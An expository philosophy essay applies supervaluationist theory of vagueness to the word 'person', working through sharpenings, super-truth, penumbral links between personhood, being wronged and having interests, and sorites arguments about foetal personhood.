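# Supervaluationism about "person": borderline persons, penumbral connections and super-truths

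## Vague words, borderline persons and sharpenings

Supervaluationism is a theory of vague words, such as "bald", "heap", "child" and "person", which have no clear boundary. Its defenders hold that speakers could make such a word precise in many acceptable ways, and that a sentence containing the word is settled only where all of those ways give the same answer. Most of the literature uses everyday examples, chiefly bald men and heaps of sand. "Person" matters more, because to call a being a person is usually to grant it a right to life and other claims on everybody else. A supervaluationist about "person" holds that some beings are persons on every acceptable way of drawing the line, others are persons on none, and borderline persons are persons on some but not all.

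### From a fertilised egg to a sixteen-year-old

A borderline case is one to which a vague word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even for somebody who knows all the relevant facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of onlookers who can't tell by looking whether a boy is obese. His mother can investigate further by dividing his weight by the square of his height, so the onlookers may only lack information. Other questions stay open after every possible inquiry, and the entry's examples include "When does a fertilized egg develop into a person?" An embryologist with a record of every cell division would seem no better placed to answer that than anyone else.

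Cases like this give rise to the sorites paradox, which McBrayer sets out for "person" in *Foetal Personhood, Vagueness and Abortion*. A sixteen-year-old girl is plainly a person. A single day of growth seems too little to turn something that is not a person into one, so she was also a person yesterday, and the day before that. Some six thousand such steps lead back to a fertilised egg, which must then be a person too. But if we start by assuming that a fertilised egg is not a person, the same reasoning run forwards implies that the sixteen-year-old is not one either. The problem gets worse with smaller steps. In *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, Dougherty imagines a zygote growing in an incubator and asks whether there is a particular millisecond, or a particular binding of protein strands, at which its moral status rises above a cat's.

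Some people think the fertilised egg is already a person. McBrayer cites the philosopher Robert Larmer, who holds that the potential for human-like consciousness is enough for personhood, so that a person exists from conception onwards. This mostly moves the difficulty to an earlier stage, since fertilisation is also a process that takes hours.

The philosophers Lee Kerckhove and Sara Waller concluded from the puzzle that "person" is incoherent and that the debate over abortion should do without it. McBrayer answers that the same reasoning would require us to give up "abuse" and "reckless driving". If driving at some speed is safe, driving one mile an hour faster is surely safe too, yet people do drive recklessly and courts are right to convict them. This is a good reason to keep the word "person", but it does not show where the argument goes wrong. That requires an account of how vague words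 work.

### Persons and human beings

Warren (1973), in *On the Moral and Legal Status of Abortion*, examined the familiar argument that it is wrong to kill innocent human beings, foetuses are innocent human beings, and so it is wrong to kill foetuses. She thought the argument used "human" in two senses. In the genetic sense, a human being is a member of the species. In the moral sense, a human being is a full member of the moral community, with the same complete set of moral rights as every other member. The first premise is self-evident only in the moral sense, and the second avoids begging the question only in the genetic sense. Warren therefore used "human" for the biological category and "person" for the moral one.

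On Warren's view, a human being whose consciousness is permanently gone but whose body lives on is no longer a person, and intelligent inhabitants of another planet would be persons without being human. She imagined a space traveller who meets completely unfamiliar creatures and has to decide whether they are people or a possible source of food. Their genes would not help him decide. She suggested that he should look for consciousness (in particular the capacity to feel pain), reasoning, self-motivated activity, the capacity to communicate on indefinitely many topics, and self-awareness.

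Warren did not require a person to have all five traits. She wrote that consciousness and reasoning might well be enough, and that a being with none of the five is certainly not a person. Her list therefore gives clear cases at both ends but little guidance about beings in the middle. She did not need to say more about them, because she believed that a foetus is clearly not a person. But in a 1982 postscript she described newborn infants as so close to being persons that killing one requires a very strong justification, and a slightly more generous reader of the same list might put an older infant on the border.

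Many philosophers reject the list. Stephen Schwarz, whom McBrayer discusses, objects that it picks out only functioning persons and would leave out an adult in a deep sleep. This kind of dispute differs from vagueness because both sides may have firm views about every case. Even if everyone accepted Warren's view, vagueness would remain. For instance, she defines reasoning as the developed capacity to solve "new and relatively complex problems", which children acquire gradually.

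### The apparatus

A sharpening is one way of making a vague word fully precise, so that it either applies or fails to apply to each thing. Much of the literature calls this a "precisification". Sharpening "child" might mean drawing the line at a person's eighteenth birthday, a day later, or a year earlier. Nobody has to adopt any of these as a new definition. Supervaluationists consider all the sharpenings to find out what the vague word, as people already use it, does and does not settle.

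A sharpening is admissible if it respects the word's clear cases and its links to other words. No admissible sharpening of "person" excludes a healthy adult or includes a pebble. *Supervaluationism and Classical Logic* (2011) illustrates the links with "baby" and "child", used as contrasting words, so if Martin is a baby on some admissible sharpening, he is not also a child on it. Such links are called penumbral connections, and they can hold even where the sentences they join are unsettled. Which sharpenings of "person" are admissible is much more contentious than these clear cases suggest.

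A sentence is super-true if it is true on every admissible sharpening, and super-false if it is false on every one. A sentence that is true on some and false on others is neither. The underlying thought, as Varzi (2007) puts it in *Supervaluationism and Its Logics*, is that the lack of precision does not matter when every sharpening yields the same value. A being is definitely a person when "this being is a person" is super-true. A truth-value gap is the status of a sentence that is neither true nor false. Borderline cases produce such gaps if truth is the same as super-truth, which some supervaluationists affirm and others deny.

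Van Fraassen (1966) developed the method in *Singular Terms, Truth-Value Gaps, and Free Logic* to deal with names that refer to nothing, rather than with vague words. He could find no plausible reason to call a sentence like "Pegasus has a white hind leg" either true or false. Logicians feared that a language with sentences that are neither would need a strange logic of its own, and van Fraassen showed that it need not. He filled the gap arbitrarily in every possible way, treating the sentence once as true and once as false, and each time worked out the compound sentences by the ordinary rules. A supervaluation assigns truth only to sentences that come out true every time, and falsity only to those that come out false every time. "Pegasus has a white hind leg" therefore still has no truth value, but "Pegasus has a white hind leg or he does not" is true, because it comes out true on both fillings.

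Henryk Mehlberg proposed something close to this for vague words in 1958, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), but later writers took up Fine's version, from *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975). Fine credited the notion of super-truth to van Fraassen, who allowed the gap left by an empty name to be filled with either truth value. Fine admitted only completions that fit what the vague word already means, and he held that "truth is super-truth".

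Fine illustrated unfinished meaning with an invented word for numbers. Every number above 15 is "nice", every number below 13 is not, and there is no further rule, so nothing settles whether 14 is nice. The gap arises because the word's meaning is incomplete. It doesn't come from ignorance, since there is no more to learn about 14 or the rule, or from ambiguity, since the word doesn't have two meanings. A speaker could close the gap by adding a rule, which would extend the meaning of "nice" without changing it. For Fine, this distinguishes vagueness from other sources of truth-value gaps, such as names that refer to nothing.

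One can doubt that a word with moral weight is vague only because speakers have left its meaning unfinished. If its vagueness were just a matter of conventions of usage, better information about usage ought to settle some hard cases. Dougherty describes someone who is unsure about an act that seems borderline wrong, and asks whether a linguistic anthropologist could end the uncertainty by reporting that the community's conventions for "wrong" do cover the act. Most people would feel that the report missed the point. The same worry arises about "person", at least for anyone who agrees with Warren that it is partly a moral word. Dougherty also notes accounts on which the vagueness lies in the world rather than in words. One can still use sharpenings on these accounts, but they would represent ways the moral facts might be settled.

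### A small model

Suppose the only difference between beings that matters to personhood is their score for the relevant capacities, a whole number from 0 to 10. A sharpening of "person" is then a threshold, and the persons on that sharpening are exactly the beings that score at or above it. Suppose also that only the thresholds 4, 5 and 6 are admissible.

| Score | Person if the threshold is 4? | If it is 5? | If it is 6? | "This being is a person" |
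|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | no | no | no | super-false |
| 4 | yes | no | no | unsettled |
| 5 | yes | yes | no | unsettled |
| 6 | yes | yes | yes | super-true |
| 7 | yes | yes | yes | super-true |

It is super-true that the being at 7 is a person and that the being at 3 is not. The being at 5 is a borderline person because it clears two thresholds but falls short of the third. Even so, "the being at 5 is a person or it is not" is super-true, just as van Fraassen counted the corresponding sentence about Pegasus as true.

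The model also illustrates the supervaluationist's answer to the sorites. The paradox needs a general premise, which in the model is that whenever a being at some score is a person, a being one point lower is a person too. If the threshold is 4, the premise fails between 4 and 3. If it is 5, the premise fails between 5 and 4, and if it is 6, between 6 and 5. The premise is therefore false on every admissible sharpening, which makes it super-false. Yet no particular step is super-false. For example, "If the being at 5 is a person, so is the being at 4" is false when the threshold is 5 and true otherwise. Fine thought that the premise is so tempting partly because the step that fails differs from one sharpening to another.

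On this view, it is super-true that some score is the lowest at which a being is a person, although there is no score of which it is super-true that it is the lowest. Critics find this hard to accept. The supervaluationist asserts that there is a cutoff but, when pressed, denies that there is a sharp boundary, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says raises a question of "ontological honesty". The usual defence is that "there is a cutoff" can be true without a sharp boundary, which would require a particular point of which it was true that the cutoff lay there. This defence is consistent, but accepting it means accepting a "there is" statement for which no example can ever be given.

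On the epistemic view, which the philosopher Timothy Williamson defends, exactly one threshold is correct and nobody can find out which. Supervaluationists deny that any hidden fact about the word or the being makes one threshold correct. On a degree view, the being at 5 is a person to some intermediate extent. For supervaluationists, each sharpening either counts the being as a person or doesn't, and the being is borderline because the sharpenings differ.

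A single scale is a simplification, because a being can have much of one of Warren's five traits and little of another. One creature might feel pain and act on its own initiative but communicate very little, while another might reason and communicate fluently but have no conception of itself. It is not obvious that either is closer to being a person, or that they are equally close. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same difficulty with colours, where two reddish patches may differ in hue, brightness and saturation without either being redder. A realistic sharpening of "person" would have to fix which traits count, how much of each a being needs, and how a surplus of one might make up for a lack of another.

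The definitions still apply in this messier setting. Suppose that one admissible sharpening requires only consciousness and reasoning, and that another also requires self-awareness. A being that is conscious and reasons but lacks self-awareness is then a borderline person, and we can classify it this way without giving it a score.

The model is also artificial because its boundaries are perfectly sharp. A being at 6 is clearly a person, a being at 5 is not clearly a person, and the lowest and highest admissible thresholds are exactly 4 and 6. Ordinary words don't have such sharp boundaries. Twilight lies between day and night, for example, but people are as unsure when twilight begins as they are when the day ends. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, which means that it can be vague which cases are borderline or which sharpenings are admissible. Someone who knew everything about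 a child's development might be unsure whether she was a person at a certain age, and also whether that age was a borderline one.

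## Links between "person", "has interests" and "can be wronged"

Two claims can both be unsettled even when the relation between them is clear. Fine illustrates this with a blob whose colour lies on the border of red and pink. Neither "the blob is red" nor "the blob is pink" is settled, but "the blob is red and it is pink" is false, because nothing is both. If the blob is also a borderline case of "small", then "the blob is pink and it is small" is unsettled, like each of its halves, rather than false.

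Fine explains the difference by how speakers could make the words precise. They could sharpen "pink" and "small" so that the blob clearly falls under both, but they couldn't do this with "pink" and "red", because wherever they drew the line between the two colours, the blob would end up on one side of it. If "person" has penumbral connections of this kind with moral words like "wronged", we can say something definite about a borderline person without first deciding whether it is a person.

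### Why a third truth value does not help

One way to handle borderline cases is to treat "unsettled" as a third truth value alongside true and false. As in elementary logic, a table for each connective then determines the value of a compound sentence from the values of its parts. Dorr (2005) sets out the usual tables in *Vagueness and many-valued logic*. The negation of an unsettled sentence is unsettled. A sentence with "and" is true if both halves are true, false if at least one half is false, and unsettled otherwise.

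When something is a borderline person, "it is a person" is unsettled, so "it is not a person" is unsettled too, and the table makes "it is a person and it is not a person" unsettled. Fine thinks this sentence is plainly false. If we changed the table so that two unsettled halves made a false whole, "it is a person and it is a person" would be false as well. But that sentence means the same as "it is a person", which is unsettled. Whatever value the table assigns to a pair of unsettled halves, it will be wrong for one of these sentences.

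Adding more truth values does not solve the problem. On a degree view, a borderline person might be a person to degree 0.5. The usual rules give a negation one minus the degree of the original sentence, and give a conjunction the lower of the degrees of its halves, so both of our sentences get 0.5. A different rule for "and" might give 0 when both halves have degree 0.5, but then both sentences would get 0. Fine compares this approach to trying to build a logic of possibility from the three values "necessary", "impossible" and "contingent". Two contingent sentences sometimes make a contingent conjunction and sometimes an impossible one, so the values of the halves don't determine the value of the whole.

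Conditionals cause similar trouble. Dorr gives three candidate tables for "if". A conditional with two unsettled parts is unsettled on one table and true on the other two. So if "it is a person" and "it can be wronged" are both unsettled for some being, all three tables give "if it is a person, it can be wronged" the same value as "if it can be wronged, it is a person". Yet most people who accept the first would want to think harder about the second. The two tables that make these conditionals true also make "if it is a person, it is not a person" true.

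Dorr mentions a possible defence. Perhaps "it is not the case that Frank is both bald and not bald" isn't true when Frank is a borderline case, but speakers are still right to assert it because they use it to convey something else. The defender would then have to explain what speakers convey, and why nobody conveys the corresponding thing by denying that the blob is pink and small.

Fine's argument counts against tables of values, but it doesn't by itself establish supervaluationism. He describes another account, adapted from intuitionistic logic, on which "the blob is red and pink" is false while "the blob is red or pink" is unsettled. He can rule this account out only if the second sentence is true. Dorr, in arguing for the usual table for "or", calls that sentence a very strange thing to assert about a patch on the border between two colours. The same doubt applies to "it is a person or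 it is not a person", which supervaluationists count as true even when neither half is.

### Speakers who accept the contradiction

Fine wrote that "P and not P" is "surely" false when P is unsettled, and gave no further argument. Ripley (2011), in *Contradictions at the borders*, complains that philosophers of several schools have treated this as too obvious to defend. He showed 149 students at the University of North Carolina seven pictures of a circle and a square. The shapes started as far apart as the screen allowed, and the circle moved gradually closer until they touched in the last picture. Each student rated one sentence for all seven pictures, on a scale from 1 ("disagree") to 7 ("agree"). One of the sentences was "The circle is near the square and it isn't near the square".

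The students mostly rejected these sentences at the two ends, where the average rating was just above 2, and agreed more in the middle. About half of them (76) gave ratings that rose to a peak and then fell. They disagreed about which picture was the most borderline, so the average for a single picture never exceeded 4.1. But the students' highest ratings averaged 5.3, and the most common was 7. Fine's view would lead one to expect a rating of 1 throughout, but only 14 students responded that way.

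Alxatib and Pelletier, in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, asked 76 students about five men of different heights in a police line-up. For a man of 5 feet 11 inches, 44.7 per cent said it was false that he "is tall", but only 25 per cent said it was true that he "is not tall". The students were more willing to call a description false than to call its negation true, as one would expect if borderline claims are neither true nor false. Yet Ripley notes that these students, like his own participants, also agreed with apparent contradictions about borderline cases.

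Fine's defenders can reply that the students were mistaken, or that they didn't really accept a contradiction. A student might have meant that the circle was near by one standard and not near by another. Ripley tested a version of this idea in which "near" can change its meaning between uses, just as "you" can refer to two different people if a speaker says it twice. Some of the students rated the shorter sentence "The circle both is and isn't near the square", where "near" occurs only once and so could have only one meaning, and they agreed with it just as much. Ripley allows that the standard might still change as people evaluate one half and then the other, and he regards this as one of the two best explanations. The other is his own view, that borderline contradictions are true as well as false. He thinks degree theories fit less well, because they make such sentences half true at most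 and many students agreed fully. Cobreros, in *Pragmatic interpretation of vague expressions*, defends another explanation, which keeps three truth values and attributes the agreement to how listeners interpret what speakers say.

These experiments make it hard to base an argument on the word "surely". They do much less to defend the truth tables, which also fail on sentences that aren't contradictions in form. On the logic Ripley favours, a conjunction of two borderline claims is always both true and false, so "the blob is pink and red" has the same status as "the blob is pink and small". Similarly, if it is unsettled whether an embryo is a person and whether anybody can wrong it, "this embryo is a person and nobody can wrong it" is both true and false. Yet somebody might be willing to call an embryo both a person and not a person, and still refuse to call it a person whom nobody can wrong.

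The two kinds of sentence would also be false for different reasons. "It is a person and it is not a person" is false, if it is, because of the words "and" and "not", and any other noun could replace "person". "The blob is red and pink" is false because of what "red" and "pink" mean. The thesis *Supervaluationism, Penumbral Connections, and the Nature of Higher-Order Vagueness* criticises Fine for counting logical truths as penumbral connections. His definition does include them, but we could learn something about persons in particular only from links that depend on the word "person".

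### Internal and external links

Fine calls a link internal if it connects different borderline cases of the same word. For example, if Herbert is bald, so is a man with fewer hairs on his head. An external link connects different words, as when a blob can't be pink if it is red. Dorr's example of two towers of equal height illustrates an internal link for "tall". Both towers may be borderline, but it is false that the left one is tall and the right one is not.

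The corresponding internal link for "person" is that whatever matches a person in every relevant capacity is a person. If newborn twins have exactly the same capacities, no admissible sharpening counts one as a person and excludes the other. Philosophers disagree about what is relevant, even though the link itself sounds undeniable. Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, thought that a baby in its first hours of life may lack even the rudimentary mental capacities that most interests require. He still ascribed rights to it, because its interests are emerging quickly and may need protection now. He denied rights to a patient whose brain damage has permanently ended all awareness. If the baby and the patient had equally little mental life, the difference for Feinberg would be the baby's future development.

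Tooley (1972), in *Abortion and Infanticide*, argues that a difference of species isn't in itself morally relevant. Anyone who thinks it seriously wrong to kill an unborn human but not an unborn kitten must therefore point to some other property that only the human has. Many people would choose its potential, and others would still insist on its species. None of them seems to misunderstand the word "person". They can all accept that two beings alike in every respect that matters to personhood are either both persons or both not. This principle is enough to give the twins the same status, but it leaves open which respects matter.

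### Three words and three thresholds

To wrong a being is to deprive it of something one owes it. Feinberg points out that people may have a duty to look after the Taj Mahal, but they don't owe this to the building, which has no good of its own. A being has interests if things can go well or badly for it, for its own sake. These points suggest two external links: whatever is a person can be wronged, and whatever can be wronged has interests.

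We can add these words to the earlier model, in which each being has a score from 0 to 10. Suppose the threshold for having interests can be set at 2, 3 or 4, the threshold for being wronged at 3, 4 or 5, and the threshold for personhood at 4, 5 or 6, as before. A sharpening of the three words together picks one threshold for each, which makes 27 combinations. The links require that the threshold for interests is never above the threshold for being wronged, and that the latter is never above the threshold for personhood. Six combinations break this rule, which leaves 21.

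A being at 4 has interests on all 21 precisifications, so "it has interests" is super-true. The other claims depend on the remaining two thresholds. In the table, a conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false.

| Wronging begins at | Personhood begins at | Can it be wronged? | Is it a person? | "If it is a person, it can be wronged" | "If it can be wronged, it is a person" |
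|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | 4 | yes | yes | true | true |
| 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 | yes | no | true | false |
| 5 | 5 or 6 | no | no | true | true |
| 5 | 4 (breaks the rule) | no | yes | false | true |

In the first three rows, which follow the rule, "it can be wronged" and "it is a person" are each sometimes true and sometimes false, so both are unsettled. But "if it is a person, it can be wronged" is true in all three rows, so it is super-true. The converse is false in the second row, so it is unsettled. A supervaluationist can therefore distinguish two conditionals that have the same value as each other in each of Dorr's tables.

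Without the ordering rule, the last row is allowed again. On some sharpenings, the being at 4 is then a person whom nobody can wrong, so the link between "person" and "can be wronged" is no longer super-true. Dropping the rule also allows combinations in which "has interests" applies from 4 upward and "can be wronged" from 3 upward, so a being at 3 can be wronged although it has no interests.

The rule that the threshold for "can be wronged" is never higher than the threshold for "person" makes a difference only for a being at 4. A being at 5 can be wronged whichever thresholds we choose, so the conditional "if it is a person, it can be wronged" is true of it without the rule. A being at 3 is not a person on any choice of thresholds, so the conditional can't be false of it either. The rule therefore matters only for beings that are borderline cases of both "person" and "can be wronged".

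### A link in meaning or a moral thesis

We are entitled to the ordering rule only if the links belong to the meanings of the words. If somebody says that a blob is both red and pink all over, we suspect that she has misunderstood one of the colour words. If somebody says that it is permissible to eat meat, her opponents usually think that she understands "permissible" but is wrong. Denying a penumbral connection has to suggest a misunderstanding, as in the colour case. If a competent speaker can deny a link, the link is a moral thesis, however convincing, and the meanings of the words don't exclude sharpenings that break it.

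The distinction matters most for borderline cases. Suppose a philosopher holds that persons can be wronged because they have plans that other people can thwart. Her argument applies to healthy adults, who are persons on every sharpening. But if the being at 4 has no plans, she has given us no reason to think that it can be wronged on the sharpenings that count it as a person. If the link were one of meaning, it could be wronged on those sharpenings whether or not it had plans.

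It can be hard to tell whether somebody has reported a link or proposed one. Fine imagines a language with no penumbral connection between "red" and "scarlet". A speaker who then requires all scarlet things to be red has made the language more precise, even though she hasn't settled any borderline case. A philosopher who persuades her readers that all persons can be wronged may likewise have added a link to the language rather than reported one.

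Feinberg and Tooley disagree about whether they are asking a conceptual or a moral question. Feinberg believes it is absurd to say that rocks have rights, but not because rocks are morally inferior. For him, whether foetuses are the kind of beings that can have rights is "a conceptual, not a moral, question". Whether they do have rights is a question of law and morals, which we can ask only after answering the conceptual one. Tooley holds that deciding what properties give something a right to life already means choosing a basic moral principle. But at one point he too appeals to meaning, calling it a conceptual truth that things without consciousness, such as ordinary machines, can't have rights.

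Fodor and Lepore, in *What Can't Be Evaluated, Can't Be Evaluated*, agree that sharpenings must respect conceptual truths, but argue that no sharpening of a borderline case can do so. Suppose Al has hair on one ninth of his head, and there is no fact of the matter about whether such a man is bald. They think the meaning of "bald" guarantees that there is no such fact. Any sharpening that makes Al bald, or not bald, would therefore violate a conceptual truth. If they are right, the threshold of 4 is illegitimate because it counts a being as a person when, by the meaning of "person", it is only a borderline one.

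The supervaluationist can answer this objection with the word "definitely". The meaning of "bald" guarantees that Al is neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald, and "definitely" concerns all the admissible sharpenings together. Even on a sharpening that counts Al as bald, he isn't definitely bald, because other sharpenings don't count him as bald. Fodor and Lepore are more persuasive when they warn against treating every convenient stipulation as a sharpening. A census office may count separated husbands as bachelors, although no married man is a bachelor. Similarly, a legislature can declare something a person for the purposes of a statute without showing that the word "person" could apply to it.

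### Persons and wrongs

Whether the first link belongs to the meaning of "person" depends on how one uses the word. Tooley treats "X is a person" as synonymous with "X has a (serious) moral right to life". Killing a being without strong justification wrongs it if it has such a right, so the link follows from his definition. The link also follows from a more common moral usage he mentions, on which a person is simply a being that has rights. It follows again if a person is a full member of the moral community, as Warren defined the term in her work on abortion.

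Other people use "person" descriptively, for a self-aware, reasoning being, and leave open what anybody owes to such a being. On this use, the link between "person" and "can be wronged" is a moral thesis. Someone who believes that nobody ever owes anybody anything can still count the persons in a lift and get the same number as everyone else, so she seems to know what a person is. Under Tooley's definition she would have to say that the lift contained no persons, which isn't how she or her critics would naturally put their disagreement.

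A supervaluationist can adopt the moral use and keep the link, but then whether a being with certain capacities is a person becomes a question about what we owe it. We couldn't first establish that it was a person and then infer that it could be wronged.

The converse link, that whatever can be wronged is a person, is a poor candidate on either use. Tooley thinks that it isn't seriously wrong to kill a newborn kitten but that it is seriously wrong to torture one for an hour. He thinks killing an adult human is worse than torturing one for an hour, since most adults would choose the torture over death. He concludes that a kitten may have a right not to be tortured without having a right to life. In his terms, it can be wronged but isn't a person. Warren (1987), in *A Critique of Regan's Animal Rights Theory*, also grants moral rights to some non-human animals, while rejecting Tom Regan's argument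 for strong animal rights. Someone who disagrees with Tooley and Warren about kittens could hardly claim that they have misunderstood the word "person".

The model as it stands has no place for Tooley's kitten, because every being that can definitely be wronged (those at 5 or above) is a person on at least one sharpening. To make room for the kitten, we would have to raise the thresholds for personhood, say to 6, 7 and 8, and give the kitten a score of 5. The ordering rule between wronging and personhood would then rule out no combination of thresholds, since even the highest threshold for wronging would be below the lowest for personhood. This revised model is probably closer to what most people think about ordinary wrongs such as cruelty. Any being developed enough to be a borderline person can presumably feel pain, and most people would say that torturing it wrongs it whether or not it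 is a person.

The link between "person" and "can be wronged" matters more if we ask about particular wrongs. It may be clear that hurting a newborn baby would wrong it but unclear, at least to someone with views like Tooley's, whether killing it would. On his definition of "person", uncertainty about whether killing the baby would wrong it is the same as uncertainty about whether it is a person, so "person" and "wrong" must be sharpened together.

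### Wrongs and interests

Feinberg's main thesis is that the beings that can have rights are exactly those that "have (or can have) interests". His first reason is that somebody must be able to represent a holder of rights, and a being without interests has nothing for anyone to represent. His second is that a holder of rights must be able to benefit, and a being without interests has no "sake" for which anyone could act. Since to violate a right is to wrong its holder, this supports the second link, that whatever can be wronged has interests.

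The history of the debate gives some evidence that the link belongs to the meaning of "right". The philosopher H. J. McCloskey denied that animals have rights, on the grounds that they have no interests. Feinberg argued that animals can have rights, but agreed that McCloskey's reason would be a good one if it were true. They disagreed about animals but both accepted the link, much as two people might disagree about the colour of a blob while agreeing that it can't be both red and pink.

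The converse, that whatever has interests can be wronged, has no such standing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* describes theories in the tradition of Aquinas and Kant that deny animals moral status but still condemn harming them, because cruelty damages the character of the human being who commits it. Feinberg discusses the legal writer John Chipman Gray, who thought laws against cruelty exist to spare animals suffering but denied that animals have rights, because they aren't genuine moral agents. Gray accepted that animals could be better or worse off, so he was not confused about interests. Even those who base rights on interests usually require more than an interest. Cochrane (2007), in *Animal Rights and Animal Experiments*, follows the philosopher Joseph Raz in holding that an individual has a right if one of its interests is sufficient to impose a duty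 on somebody else, and an interest may be too slight to do that.

Harmless trespass raises another doubt about the original link. Suppose a man lets himself into a stranger's house while she is away, naps in an armchair and leaves everything as he found it, and she never finds out. Many people would say that he wronged her, though it is hard to name anything that went worse for her. The case weakens one argument for the link, because if some wrongs damage no interest, it is less obvious why a being should need interests in order to be wronged. It is not a counterexample to the link itself, since the householder does have interests.

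Feinberg's libel example suggests a reply. If someone spreads a libel about him among hundreds of people in a remote part of the country, he thinks they have injured him even if he never hears of it. He would be distressed to find out, and he takes this to show that he already had an interest in his good name, apart from any interest in avoiding distress. The householder would also be upset to find out, so perhaps she has an interest in deciding who enters her home. The reply is plausible in this case, but if we always infer an interest from the fact that someone would resent the act, we will never find a wrong without an interest, and we will learn little from the link about what interests are.

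The claim that whatever can be wronged has interests must be changed to cover the dead and the unborn. Feinberg says that foetuses are temporarily incapable of having interests but can have rights, because we can protect their future interests now. If a doctor negligently injures a foetus, the child may have a right to sue after birth. Feinberg also thinks that we owe it to people who have recently died not to tell damaging lies about them, though he admits that this stretches his principle nearly as far as it can go. So even Feinberg, who defends the link, can accept at most that whatever can be wronged has interests, had them or will have them.

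Careful speakers also disagree about how to describe such cases. Feinberg regards an unborn child's present right to property as a protection for an interest the child will have later. Tooley is inclined to say that a young child who stands to receive an estate has no right to it yet but will acquire one on growing up, and that nobody else has a right to it in the meantime. Neither seems to have misused the word "right", so its meaning apparently doesn't settle whether a future interest is enough for a present right.

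The hardest test is a possible agent that reasons, keeps its promises and pursues projects over many years, but never feels pleasure, pain or any emotion. Suppose somebody lies to this agent to get its help. Is the agent wronged? Feinberg builds interests out of desires and aims, which require beliefs, and this agent has beliefs and aims, so it seems to have interests. But when he explains why trees have no interests, he adds that they can't know satisfaction or frustration, pleasure or pain, which suggests that the agent has none either. Tooley requires a holder of rights to be a subject of experiences, so for him the answer would depend on whether the agent's thinking was conscious. He adds this condition because, on a purely behavioural reading of "desire", a machine that looks for a socket to recharge its batteries would desire to be recharged.

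Some philosophers think that rights protect a being's choices rather than its welfare. They could say that the liar wrongs the agent by bypassing its judgement, even though the agent has no interests because nothing feels good or bad to it. If this position is coherent, then for anyone who takes interests to require feeling, the second link is a moral thesis rather than a link in meaning. We could keep it as a link in meaning by counting whatever an agent aims at as one of its interests. But then showing that a being had aims would be enough to show that it had interests, and this would not tell us whether its life could go well or badly in any way that it felt.

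The agent also shows why the ordering rule can't rest on a single score. It would score very high for reasoning and zero for feeling. If personhood depends mainly on reasoning and interests depend on feeling, the agent could be a clear person without interests, and no choice of thresholds on one scale could represent that. With a separate scale for each capacity, a supervaluationist who wanted to keep both links would have to treat every combination of sharpenings that made the agent a person without interests as inadmissible. Someone who thinks the agent is such a person would object that this settles a moral question by a rule about words.

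## The view that claims about borderline persons lack a truth value

So far, calling a sentence unsettled has meant only that it is true on some admissible sharpenings and false on others. Someone could accept this and still think the sentence is either true or false. Fine went further in 1975 by identifying truth with super-truth and falsity with super-falsity. On this view, called the gap view, "the being at 5 is a person" is neither true nor false. Rosanna Keefe defended the view at book length in *Theories of Vagueness* (2000).

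### The case for gaps

Fine describes the view as a "principle of non-pedantry", on which truth "is secured if it does not turn upon what one means". Suppose a nurse says that the patient in the next room, an ordinary adult, is a person. Her claim is true on every sharpening, so she doesn't need to choose one. If she says the same about the being at 5, the truth of her claim depends on a choice of sharpening that no speaker has made. On the gap view, her claim is then neither true nor false.

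A defender of truth-value gaps can keep every tautology of classical logic, just as van Fraassen could for sentences about Pegasus. On the three-valued tables that Fine considered, by contrast, no sentence is a logical truth, because a compound is always unsettled when all its simplest parts are. Anybody who gives up "it is a person or it is not" must also either give up "if it is a person, it is a person" or stop defining "if p, then q" as "not p, or q". Fine doubted that anybody would know which to choose, since our intuitions don't settle it. He also argued more formally that his account is the only one to meet certain reasonable conditions.

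Truth-value gaps would also explain why no inquiry finds the point at which a person begins. The argument, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that nobody can know the truth value of a statement that has none. An embryologist who had a record of every cell division and still couldn't find that point would not have missed a fact. Williams adds in *Indeterminate Oughts* that when we are uncertain in the ordinary way, we also wonder what the answer is, gather evidence, and hope or fear that it will turn out one way. These responses seem out of place once we know that there is no fact to find.

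Still, the failure of inquiry doesn't favour gaps very strongly. On Williamson's epistemic view, as Williams explains it, "person" has a sharp boundary, but small changes in how other people used the word would have moved it. A correct guess about the boundary could therefore easily have been wrong, so it wouldn't be knowledge. Also, a couple deciding what to do with their frozen embryos may know all the biology and still feel that they are trying to find something out. A defender of gaps has to reply that the couple are really asking what to do, or are mistaken in thinking there is anything to find.

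### A first person without a first score

The general premise of the sorites, that a being one point below a person is always a person too, is false on every admissible sharpening. People are reluctant to reject it because they think doing so would commit them to a sharp boundary. Fine finds two mistakes in this reasoning. The first is to infer "the premise is false" from "the premise is not true", which is invalid if there are truth-value gaps. The second is to infer "the word 'person' is precise" from "some score is the first at which a being is a person". The second mistake is the important one, since on his view the premise is false. The model, with its thresholds of 4, 5 and 6, illustrates it.

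| Sentence | Threshold 4 | Threshold 5 | Threshold 6 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "4 is the first score at which a being is a person" | true | false | false | unsettled |
| "5 is the first score at which a being is a person" | false | true | false | unsettled |
| "6 is the first score at which a being is a person" | false | false | true | unsettled |
| "Some score is the first at which a being is a person" | true | true | true | super-true |

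For any other score, the claim that it is the first is super-false. Stated with the word "definitely", the result is that "Definitely, some score is the first" is true, while "some score is definitely the first" is false. "Person" would have a sharp boundary only if the second sentence were true.

The paradox is often stated as a long list of steps, without a general premise: if the being at 7 is a person, so is the being at 6; if the being at 6 is a person, so is the being at 5; and so on. On the gap view this argument is valid, but the three steps from 6 down to 3 are unsettled, so not all of its premises are true. No step is false, which fits the experience of going through the argument and not finding a false one.

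Fine suggests that we are also misled because any particular cutoff would look arbitrary. This has nothing to do with vagueness as such. If some number of straws doesn't break a camel's back, we are tempted to say that one more won't either, and the number that does break it will look just as arbitrary.

### Kerckhove and Waller against McBrayer

In *Fetal Personhood and the Sorites Paradox* (1998), Kerckhove and Waller argued that the sorites makes "person" useless in the debate over abortion. As McBrayer reconstructs their argument, a word can be morally useful only if it is precise or the sorites can be solved. "Person" isn't precise, and they found that none of the proposed solutions succeeded. They accepted that the sorites is valid and concluded that we should reject certain words as illegitimate.

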